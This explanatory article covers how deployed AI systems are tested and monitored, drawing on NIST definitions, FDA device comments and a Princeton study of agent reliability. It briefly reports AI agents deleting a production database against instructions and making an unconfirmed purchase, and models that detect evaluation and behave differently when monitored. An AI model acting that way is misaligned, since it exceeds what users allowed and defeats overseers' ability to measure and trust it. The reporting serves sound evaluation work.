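# Validity and Reliability of Deployed AI Systems: Ongoing Testing, Monitoring and the Severity of Failures

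## What it means for a deployed AI system to be valid and reliable

An AI system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Engineers have long applied both terms to pumps, aircraft parts and laboratory instruments. They matter for AI because organisations now use AI systems to read scans, screen loan applications, answer customers and write software, and a system that did well in the laboratory may do worse among real users. The people who run these systems therefore keep checking them after release and must judge how serious each failure is, since some do far more harm than others.

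In the United States, much of the vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Its main document on the subject, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is a voluntary guide for organisations in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

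### Four definitions

NIST took its definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC. Validation comes from ISO 9000:2015, a vocabulary of quality management, and means "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence", that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. The definitions of reliability, accuracy and robustness come from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary of trustworthiness. (NIST's text places reliability "in the same standard" as validation, which is a slip; the citation beside it is to the 2022 document.)

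Accuracy is how close a system's results are to the true values, or to the values that people accept as true. Robustness, which NIST also calls generalizability, is how well a system maintains its performance when circumstances change. NIST says that anyone who reports an accuracy figure should describe the test set behind it, and that the test set should resemble the conditions of expected use. It also says that a robust system need not be right everywhere, but should keep harm to people low in unexpected settings, for instance by handing an unfamiliar case to a person.

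A system can be reliable without being valid. In an invented example, an ambulance service installs software that estimates arrival times, and its dispatchers need estimates within three minutes of the truth. The developers of program A specified that it should compute driving time from the station, and it does so without a fault for a year. But crews need five minutes to get out of the door, so program A estimates 15 minutes whenever the true time is 20. It is reliable because it always meets its specification, but it is not valid because its estimates are never accurate enough for the dispatchers. On the same journeys, program B estimates 10 minutes half the time and 30 minutes the other half. An analyst who looked only at the average, which is exactly right, would call program B valid, but every estimate is 10 minutes off, so dispatchers can't use any of them.

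Program A counts as reliable only if "as required" means "as specified". If the requirement is the dispatchers' three minutes, program A fails every time and is not reliable either. The ISO wording does not settle which requirement counts, so a claim that a system is reliable means little until someone states the requirement. The same is true of the operating conditions, meaning the users, inputs, tools and setting that the claim covers. For example, evidence that a coding assistant works well when it can only read files does not show that it will work well when it can also delete them.

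NIST notes that accuracy and robustness can conflict. It does not explain how, but one common cause is a program relying on a pattern that later changes. Suppose a third program learns that calls logged at one desk always come from nearby streets. This shortcut makes its estimates more accurate until the service reorganises its desks. A developer who removes the shortcut gives up some accuracy now so that the program performs better after such a change.

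### Why NIST puts these qualities at the base

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system and counts validity and reliability together as one of them. The other six are safety, security with resilience, accountability with transparency, explainability with interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base under the others because NIST regards it as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. NIST doesn't argue the point at length, but the other characteristics can't make up for wrong or meaningless output. A clear explanation doesn't correct a wrong diagnosis, and good encryption doesn't make a credit score meaningful. NIST makes a similar point when it calls inaccurate systems undesirable even if they are secure, private and transparent.

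A system must be valid and reliable to be trustworthy as a whole, but it can have some characteristics of trustworthiness, such as safety, without being valid. A self-driving car that never leaves its parking space is quite safe, but it is not valid because it does not drive anywhere. Validity and reliability are not sufficient for trustworthiness either, since NIST also considers accurate but opaque systems undesirable.

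NIST ends its section on validity and reliability with the two points that matter most for anyone running a system. It says that organisations often assess these qualities in deployed systems "by ongoing testing or monitoring that confirms a system is performing as intended", and that measurement should take into account "that certain types of failures can cause greater harm".

The statement about testing and monitoring describes a practice but gives no evidence that it works. In using the word "confirms", NIST assumes that testing and monitoring can show a system is performing as intended, which many people dispute. The statement about harm is advice, but NIST gives no scale of severity, weights or limit on the rate of the worst failures to help organisations apply it. Elsewhere in the document, NIST likewise declines to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate and leaves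 the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment.

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, though little of the work is public. It had originally expected to hold a formal review by 2028. According to a notice at the top of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) online, the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the institute to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, has a one-line notice of the revision but no link to a draft, and no draft seems to have come out by early December 2026. NIST has published additions to the framework: a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026. The topic page NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed in September 2026, still lists the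 framework under its original name. The section on validity and reliability doesn't mention any of the three subjects the White House named, so its definitions may well survive, though NIST could change more than it was told to.

### Counting errors

Many deployed systems answer a yes-or-no question, and the same few measures for these systems appear throughout the literature, all calculated from one table of counts. For example, a hospital program might screen 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a dangerous infection, and raise an alert for each patient it classifies as infected.

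| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 true positives | 95 false positives | 135 |
| No alert | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false positive is an alert for a patient without the infection, and a false negative is a missed infection. Sensitivity is the share of real infections that the program catches, which here is 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, which here is 40 of 135, or about 30%. A nurse on this ward would see more than two false alarms for every correct alert.

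For yes-or-no answers, accuracy is usually the share of all answers that are correct, here 895 of 1,000, or 89.5%. A program that never raised an alert would miss every infection but still score 95%, because 950 of the patients have no infection. When a condition is rare, ranking systems by accuracy alone can put a useless system above a useful one.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the same program is used in a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have the infection, and it still catches 80% of infections and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy patients. It produces 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so positive predictive value drops from about 30% to about 7% even though the program has not changed.

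Most such programs compute a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more infections but also sets off more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is the share of healthy patients who trigger an alert, for every possible threshold. The table gives one point on the curve, a sensitivity of 80% at a false positive rate of 10%. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen infected patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect ranking.

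Because the AUC covers all thresholds, it does not measure performance at the one the hospital chose. If an update halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but many alerts would stop if the hospital kept its threshold.

### Testing, monitoring and drift

Ongoing testing means repeatedly running chosen cases with known answers through a system after release. Monitoring means measuring what the system does on real cases while it is in use. The ambulance service could test its system every Monday by replaying the same 500 past calls, whose true arrival times it knows, and monitor it every evening by comparing that day's estimates with that day's arrivals. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) treats the two as separate duties, with separate headings for performance monitoring and testing in its framework for bank examiners.

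The two kinds of check can catch different problems. If the score on the 500 old calls falls, the software must have changed, perhaps through a supplier's update, since the calls are the same as before. Detecting a change in the city requires checking the software on today's calls, which is possible only if someone learns the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or actual outcome for each output. Ambulances arrive within the hour, so the ambulance service has its ground truth by evening. At the hospital, staff examine the patients who trigger an alert and soon know which alerts were false, so they can calculate positive predictive value from everyday records. But if nobody tests the patients without an alert, some missed infections never come to light, and the hospital cannot calculate sensitivity.

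Drift is the main reason to keep checking a system that nobody has altered. It is a change, after testing, in the inputs or in how they relate to the correct answers. If X is the input and Y the correct answer, the first kind of drift is a change in P(X), the frequency of each kind of case, and the second is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each answer for a given input. For example, if a new housing estate opens 20 kilometres out, the ambulance software starts to receive long journeys that were rare in testing, and its estimates for them may or may not be accurate. If a bridge closes instead, the software receives the same addresses at the same hours as before, but the correct answers change.

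An operator can detect new kinds of input without ground truth by comparing this month's inputs with last year's. The closed bridge doesn't change the inputs, so an operator can detect it only from the actual arrival times. Where ground truth comes late or never, a system can make this kind of error for a long time before anyone notices.

NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the online Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, lists "data drift" and "model drift" as reasons to reassess metrics regularly, but defines neither. People often use "model drift" loosely, for any decline in a system's performance. A supplier's update should be classed separately, because the change is in the system rather than in the world. The Playbook also advises organisations to compare performance before and after deployment, to set acceptable limits in advance, and to plan what to do when the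 system exceeds them.

### Failure, harm and severity

A failure is an output or action that does not meet the stated requirement. Harm is a bad effect on a person, and failures often cause none. An estimate that is off by ten minutes is a failure whether the patient has a sprained ankle or is in cardiac arrest. Harm can also occur without a failure when the requirement is incomplete. Program A met its specification on every call, yet a dispatcher who trusted it would have told every caller that help would arrive sooner than it did.

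Severity is how much harm a failure causes or could cause, regardless of how often it happens. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Most of the measures in the previous pages capture only frequency. A second infection program, tried on the same 1,000 patients, might miss 40 infections and raise 65 false alarms. It would make 105 errors, as many as the program in the table, and so have the same accuracy of 89.5%, but it would leave 30 more people with a dangerous infection and no alert.

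Sorting errors into false positives and false negatives only partly captures their severity. A missed infection counts as one false negative whether a doctor spots it an hour later or nobody does, though the second is much worse. NIST observes in the Playbook that classical measures average across test cases, and that risk management becomes more reliable when measurement also covers "pockets of failures" where the consequences may be significant. An average over 1,000 patients can hide such a pocket, for example if most of the missed infections are in newborns.

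People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about what evidence is enough to call a deployed system valid and reliable. NIST concedes that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. Some people still think thorough testing before release is enough, as long as the developer controls later changes. Others want continuous measurement in use, the subject of a separate NIST report in 2026. Still others doubt that tests or monitoring can ever establish that a severe failure is very rare. People also disagree about how to count the failures that are found. Some would weight each failure by the harm it can do, some would set a fixed limit on the worst kinds that good results elsewhere cannot offset, and others would report plain rates and let readers judge the harm.

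## The case for testing before release and controlling changes

In a test before release, the evaluator already knows the correct answers, whereas ground truth may come late or never once a system is in use. This is one reason many manufacturers rely on testing before release and strict control of later changes.

A test is also easy to repeat. If two suppliers offer arrival-time software, the ambulance service can run both programs on the same 1,000 calls from last year. Any difference in their scores then comes from the programs rather than from differences in road conditions. An outside expert can rerun the test to check the result. The evaluator can also include rare cases. Heavy snow may fall on only three days a year, but a test can include snow calls from the past ten winters, while someone who only monitors the live system has to wait for it to snow.

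The strongest argument for testing before release is that a test exposes nobody to harm. When a program fails on an emergency call from last year, no patient waits longer for an ambulance. Monitoring usually detects a dangerous fault only after the system has made a mistake with a real person, which is a serious drawback if the mistake could be fatal.

The obvious objection to this view is that things change after the test. The developer can control changes to the system by locking the model, which means keeping its parameters fixed after release, and by retesting whenever it alters something. A locked model can still go wrong when the world changes, as when the bridge closes. For such failures, supporters of this view rely on the complaint and correction procedures that makers of regulated products must have anyway.

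### What device makers told the FDA

Medical device makers made this case to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates their products, in response to its 2025 request for comment, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports the main replies in *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

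AdvaMed, a trade association, opposed "new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI" and asked the agency to use existing quality systems and rules. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) listed what those rules require, citing clauses of ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. Makers must monitor feedback (clause 8.2.1), handle complaints (8.2.2), control products that don't meet requirements (8.3) and make improvements, partly by monitoring products on the market (8.5). Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said makers already collect device logs and complaints.

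Suppose a radiologist reports that a program missed a fracture. The maker records the complaint and investigates whether the program failed to meet its requirement. If it did, the maker has to deal with the faulty version, find and correct the cause, and test the corrected program before releasing it. These steps apply whether or not the product contains AI.

The associations also point to the checks made before a sale. AdvaMed's *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025) says that FDA reviewers already consider data quality, unwanted bias and performance in the intended patient population. The device makers do not reject all monitoring in use, since reading device logs is a form of it. MedTech Dive reported that they oppose a universal requirement to monitor after release and want the duties to depend on risk. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and health care providers,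 gave an example of duties scaled to risk, from mandatory studies after release for high-risk devices to lighter oversight of administrative software.

These groups have a financial interest in fewer new duties, and the passages RAPS quotes describe existing obligations but do not show how often complaints reveal an AI system's errors. AdvaMed and MDMA have also resisted detailed pre-release rules. According to RAPS, both asked the FDA in 2025 to comprehensively revise its draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit before marketing them.

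The American Hospital Association, which put the number of AI devices with FDA approval at over 1,240, told the FDA that its adverse event form has broad categories for malfunction, injury and death but no details on risks specific to AI. A more basic problem is that somebody has to notice an error before reporting it. A surgeon notices when an endoscope breaks, but a doctor who receives no alert for an infected patient may not know that the program failed.

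### Planning changes in advance

Device makers must normally make a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits hardware better than software that its developer wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

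The FDA asks the maker to describe the specific changes it intends to make. It also asks for a protocol for each change, covering how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the new version and deliver the update to users. Finally, the maker assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might interact.

The maker of the hospital's infection program might plan to retrain it every quarter on recent patients. Its protocol would require testing each new version on 2,000 patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. The new version would have to catch at least 80% of infections, raise false alarms for no more than 10% of healthy patients and do no worse in newborns than the version in use. If it failed any of these requirements, the maker would keep the old version. Predicting kidney failure as well would be a new use outside the plan and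 would need a new submission.

Such a plan is useful mainly because the maker commits to a pass mark before anyone has seen the results. The maker can still undermine it by reusing the test. If it tries twenty versions on the same 2,000 patients and releases the best, that version's score is partly due to luck, so a careful protocol requires new cases. A hospital also has less control over changes when it builds its software on another company's language model. Unless the supplier lets it stay on a fixed version or warns it of updates, the hospital may not know when to retest.

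### How to run a sound test

A test needs a requirement to test against. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) distinguishes validation from verification, which checks a system only against its specification. Program A, which ignored the time crews need to set off, would pass verification and fail validation. To avoid this, the ambulance service could start from what its dispatchers need and require that at least 95% of estimates fall within three minutes of the true arrival time.

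It would then state the operating conditions, for example emergency calls in its own area, at any hour, with the live traffic feed working. It would draw 1,000 calls at random from last year's calls under those conditions, leaving out any the developer used for training. A random draw gives roughly the same mix of easy and hard journeys as real work. Someone should also check the recorded arrival times, because a wrong entry can make the program look wrong when it was right.

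Suppose a new program is within three minutes on 970 of the 1,000 calls, or 97%. Another 1,000 calls would have given a slightly different figure, so the service needs to know how far off this one might be. With p as the observed rate and n as the number of calls, the usual approximation is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.97 × 0.03/1,000) ≈ 0.0054

95% confidence interval = 0.97 ± 1.96 × 0.0054 ≈ 95.9% to 98.1%

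If the service repeated the exercise many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals it calculated in this way would contain the program's true rate. The whole interval here lies above the required 95%, so the program passes. With 97 correct out of 100, the observed rate would be the same but the margin would be more than three points either way, and the service could not rule out a true rate of 94%. To halve the margin, it needs four times as many calls. (The approximation works badly for small samples and for rates very close to 100%. Wilson's method, which copes better, gives 95.7% to 97.9% for the 1,000 calls.)

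The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and only if the calls are independent of one another. A thousand calls from a single snowstorm would contain much less information than a thousand independent calls. The interval also doesn't account for wrong entries in the records or changes in the city since last year.

A program can also pass overall but fail for one group. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 calls came from outlying villages, and the program was within three minutes on only 48 of them, or 80%. The interval for the villages runs from about 70% to 90%, so the program almost certainly fails the requirement there, even though its rate elsewhere is 98%. The service could have the program improved or stop using it for the villages. The service should choose which groups to check before it sees the results, because about one group in 20 will look unusual by chance.

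The evaluator can also deliberately vary the inputs. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of customers' questions correctly, but only 68% after testers reword them without changing their meaning. A simple measure of robustness is the second rate divided by the first, 68/80 = 0.85, which means the chatbot keeps 85% of its accuracy. A much worse chatbot that fell from 40% to 34% would have the same ratio, so the ratio is useful only alongside the accuracy.

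Testing each case once is enough for software that always gives the same output for the same input, but systems built on language models often give different outputs. Suppose such a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task, independent of other attempts. The probability of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A system that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth will succeed eight times in a row on 90% of tasks. Both systems have an average accuracy of 90%, but the second system's operator can learn which tasks fail and give them to a person, which isn't possible when any task might fail.

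After every change, the service should rerun the whole test and compare the old and new versions call by call. If the score rises from 970 to 975, the update may have corrected 15 estimates and made 10 correct ones wrong. The service will want to look at those 10 calls before it installs the update.

### NIST's draft framework for designing tests

An organisation with less obvious requirements than the ambulance service may not know what to test. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces an August 2026 draft, AI 200-2, that addresses this problem. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A TEVV-Athlon is an assessment an organisation assembles for its own purposes from "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

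*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026), by the consultant Larry Marks, lists the framework's four stages. In "articulate and organize", the organisation states what it wants to find out and arranges the evaluation around that. In "define and construct", it decides what to measure and how. In "apply and measure", it runs the evaluation, and in "synthesize and interrogate", it works out what the results mean for its decision. The ambulance service might begin by asking whether dispatchers can safely promise callers an arrival time. It might then design a replay of old calls and a trial with working dispatchers, run both, and conclude that the program is good enough for the city but not for the villages.

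NIST sets no standard list of tests that every system must pass. According to Marks, the draft includes a warning about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it their target. A developer can tune a system to a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, without making it better at real work. NIST therefore recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real settings. Marks adds that companies buying AI products often receive only the vendor's results, so they should ask whether those results are evidence of how the product will perform in their intended use. Because NIST leaves the choice of tests open, an organisation that wants a favourable result can design an easy test.

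NIST is similarly cautious about automated benchmarks, the cheapest kind of test. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced another draft in January 2026, says they cannot meet every evaluation objective but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

### Testing AI agents for more than accuracy

Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that current benchmarks measure accuracy almost exclusively. To show what else a test can measure, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They tested the models as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases.

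The researchers use "reliability" in a wider sense than ISO does. They say that the classical definition requires a clear idea of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and that agents so far have none of these. They instead measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four properties that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. They use "safety" to mean only that failures are rare and limited in severity.

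The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks, in which an agent changes bookings or issues refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave each agent five rewordings of each task, made its tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of its data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules and harmful errors.

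The twelve metrics all run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Property | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the sequence of actions |
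| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar resources |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Wording | Accuracy on reworded tasks ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and actual success rate |
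| | Discrimination | Probability that a success has higher confidence than a failure (an AUC) |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average weight of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation |

For outcome consistency, a task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails therefore counts as perfectly consistent, which the researchers intended so that consistency would be measured separately from ability. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The researchers leave safety out because an agent could behave well 99% of the time, do catastrophic harm the other 1%, and still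 have a high average.

Their main finding is that reliability rose much less than accuracy over the two years. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In the detailed scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

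The separate metrics moved in different directions. Agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but several did markedly worse when the researchers reworded the task. They tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration, or how closely average confidence matches the actual success rate, improved in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to tell which particular tasks they had failed, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker has a discrimination score of 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

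Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but this depends on how they converted scores from GPT-4o, which rated each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions labelled scores of 6 to 8 "high" and gave exposure of personal data as an example. The researchers counted errors with those scores as medium, with a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.

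The gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability is real but hard to measure. The least accurate agent on the tracker has a reliability score of 0.69, and the top-ranked agent, with an accuracy of 74.6%, scores 0.87. But accuracy had much more room to rise. Between these two agents, the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability, a smaller difference than the raw figures suggest. On the other hand, part of the reliability score rises automatically with accuracy. An agent that always reports 90% confidence gets a Brier-based score of 0.33 if it succeeds on 17% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeds on 80%, even though it is no better at judging its own work. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore only reflect the gain in accuracy.

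The researchers acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks and a single software setup for each, relied on a language model to judge safety, and made subjective choices about what to measure. They also turned off random sampling in the models' output where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that agents will reach perfect reliability in three years, as a straight-line projection suggests, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. In response to the objection that unpredictable failures won't matter once agents are accurate enough, they argue that high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

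The Princeton team's experience also shows how a test with known answers can go wrong. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, which is why only 26 remained. The team found that the agents' calibration looked better on the corrected set than on the full one, since a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. On GAIA, the team discovered that agents could find the answers in a file left in the working directory or in copies of the benchmark online. Readers of the preprint spotted an error in the formula for outcome consistency, which had given a score of zero to every task without a unanimous result. The team fixed all of these problems for the final version. This is a point in favour of testing, since outsiders can rarely check a company's private monitoring records as they checked these tests.

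Rabanser and colleagues think tests like theirs could have given early warning of some well-known failures. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against instructions, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The researchers matched each incident to a metric that might have revealed the weakness, but they did not test the three systems, so their claim is plausible but unproven. They recommend that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial stage, with stricter limits for agents that act without human review. A system that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may still be useful to someone who checks its work.

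### What a test cannot cover

Supporters of this position have to concede that a test result applies only to the version and conditions tested. In its 2025 outline, NIST describes evaluation results as "time-bound" because the setting can change and some systems keep learning. Rabanser and colleagues want agents retested at regular intervals because an agent's performance may decline unnoticed.

Supporters can accept all this and still propose another test as the remedy. Retesting after each update deals with changes that the developer makes or hears about, but a change control plan does not require a new test when the bridge closes, and replaying last year's calls would not reveal the problem anyway.

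## The case for measuring performance continuously in use

If the ambulance service compared every estimate with the actual arrival time, it would notice the closed bridge within a day or so. Supporters of continuous measurement want such comparisons to be routine, because conditions in use differ from those in any test and keep changing.

The FDA made this argument in the request for comment that the device makers were answering. It said that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which give a baseline but "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Performance can change when a hospital treats different patients, follows new clinical guidelines or changes how the device fits into its work. The FDA asked how people measure performance in use, what leads them to look more closely, and how they divide the work between human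 experts and automated checks. It proposed no rules, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

In NIST's March 2026 report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues argue more broadly that controlled tests cannot reproduce the behaviour of real users, the changing mix of inputs or the variation in a model's own outputs. Replaying last year's emergency calls, for instance, cannot show how dispatchers will respond to the software. One may distrust it and add five minutes to every estimate, while another may trust it so much that she stops warning callers about snow.

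Because outputs vary, a tester who asks each question once may also miss errors that will appear when thousands of customers use the system. Rao and colleagues add that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply methods that engineers developed for machines and similarly conclude that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its tools or the documents it searches change.

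All of these authors want monitoring in addition to tests. They differ from the device makers mainly over whether to look for failures or wait for reports. Complaints miss the errors that nobody notices, and they don't show how often the program was used. Pan and colleagues see this second weakness in incident reports generally. If complaints about a program double from 6 in February to 12 in March, it may be getting worse, or the hospital may have used it twice as much.

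### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two had 33 federal experts and 26 experts from universities, companies and civil society, and the third had 157 participants. NIST gives the total as more than 250, but these figures add up to 216. The staff also reviewed 87 papers published up to June 2025. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshop notes and the papers by theme, and arrived at six categories of monitoring.

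| Category | What the operator measures | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers come late, cost a lot or don't exist |
| Operation | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people use the system, and whether its outputs are clear and good | Surveys attract mainly unhappy users |
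| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | A model may behave better when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Rules differ between places and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any single incident |

Validity and reliability belong mostly to the first category, where practitioners had a fair idea of what to measure but wanted to know how. They lacked agreed baselines, thresholds for action and good sets of correct answers, and they found drift hard to detect. The workshops paid more attention to human factors than the papers did. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean researchers have neglected the subject.

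Other problems apply to more than one category. Participants complained that there are no trusted standards and that little information passes between the company that makes a model and the companies that build on it. One said it was unclear what to do once an anomaly appears. Several mentioned the cost, the shortage of qualified staff and the risk to users' privacy. Incentives are also weak, because customers may not pay for monitoring and companies have reasons to keep incidents to themselves.

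The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult. But the participants already had an interest in monitoring, and NIST collected opinions rather than results, so field evidence is needed to show how often monitoring finds a serious failure in time.

### How a monitoring system works

A hospital might use a language model to summarise the 1,000 referral letters it receives each day. A summary fails if it leaves out or misstates a fact the specialist needs.

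The hospital first has to log each letter's text and summary, the time, the model version and the instructions the model received. Without the version, staff could not tell later whether errors began with an update. Staff also need the total number of summaries in the log to calculate an error rate. Because the letters contain medical details, the hospital has to restrict who can read the log and decide how long to keep it.

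Nurses can't check 1,000 summaries a day, so the hospital draws 100 at random for them to check. If they checked only the summaries that doctors complained about, the system would look much worse than it is. The hospital can review high-stakes letters more often, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall error rate.

A nurse then establishes the ground truth for each sampled letter by listing its important facts before looking at the summary, because a fluent summary makes an omission easy to overlook. A second nurse repeats some of this work so that the hospital knows how often two careful readers disagree.

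This step is harder for the infection program. Only 10 of the 865 patients without an alert had the infection, so a random sample of 100 would include about one infected patient. The hospital would need many such samples to estimate how many infections the program misses.

The hospital needs a baseline to judge whether an error rate is unusual. It can get one before launch through two months of silent running, in which the system summarises real letters but only the reviewing nurses see the summaries. The specialists go on reading the letters themselves. If the nurses check 6,000 summaries and find 120 errors, the baseline is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6% to 2.4%.

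Silent running uses real inputs without putting patients at risk. But it doesn't show how specialists will use the summaries, and a two-month run in summer reveals little about how the system will perform in winter. It also works poorly for agents, because an agent that books appointments has to change the calendar before it can deal with the consequences, and a silent run doesn't let it make changes.

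A baseline shows the hospital how the system normally performs, which may not be good enough. If the specialists need an error rate below 1%, a system that stays at 2% is failing, but an alarm that responds only to change will never go off.

When an alarm goes off, staff first check that the rise in errors is real, because a new reviewer who marks more strictly would also record more errors. They then compare errors by model version, clinic and type of letter. The comparison might show that most of the new errors come from one clinic that has started sending scanned handwriting.

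The hospital could then have people read that clinic's letters, return to an earlier version of the model or switch the system off. Switching it off requires a fallback, and a hospital that no longer employs anyone to read letters doesn't have one. After repairing the system, the hospital retests it and resumes measuring. Engineers call this cycle a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Pan and colleagues recommend it for AI, with retraining or a tighter permission as the repair.

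### Repeated test cases, reviewers and model judges

Besides checking the daily sample, the hospital can run the same 200 old letters through the system every night, as the ambulance service does with its 500 calls. A language model's score will vary a little from night to night even if nothing has changed, so the hospital should run the set several times before launch to learn the normal range. It should also keep the letters private and replace some of them now and then, so that a developer can't tune the model to them.

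Human review is slow. If each check takes six minutes, 100 checks a day take ten hours. Some of the practitioners who spoke to NIST doubted that reviewers could keep pace with rapid rollouts. An operator can instead use a second language model as a judge to check every summary, but the judge also makes mistakes.

Say the judge flags 80% of bad summaries and 5% of good ones. When 2% of summaries are bad, the share it flags is

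0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%

and three quarters of those flags are wrong. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the share flagged rises only to 8.0%. The hospital can work back to the true rate if it knows how well the judge performs:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate) = (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%

The correction becomes inaccurate if the judge's error rates change. Suppose the supplier updates the judge and its false-flag rate rises from 5% to 6.5%. The share of summaries flagged then rises to 8.0%, as it would if the system's errors had doubled. Nurses therefore need to keep checking a random sample of the judge's decisions, including the summaries it passed. The judge may also miss the kinds of error the system makes, especially if both are versions of the same model.

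### Three signals and what each can miss

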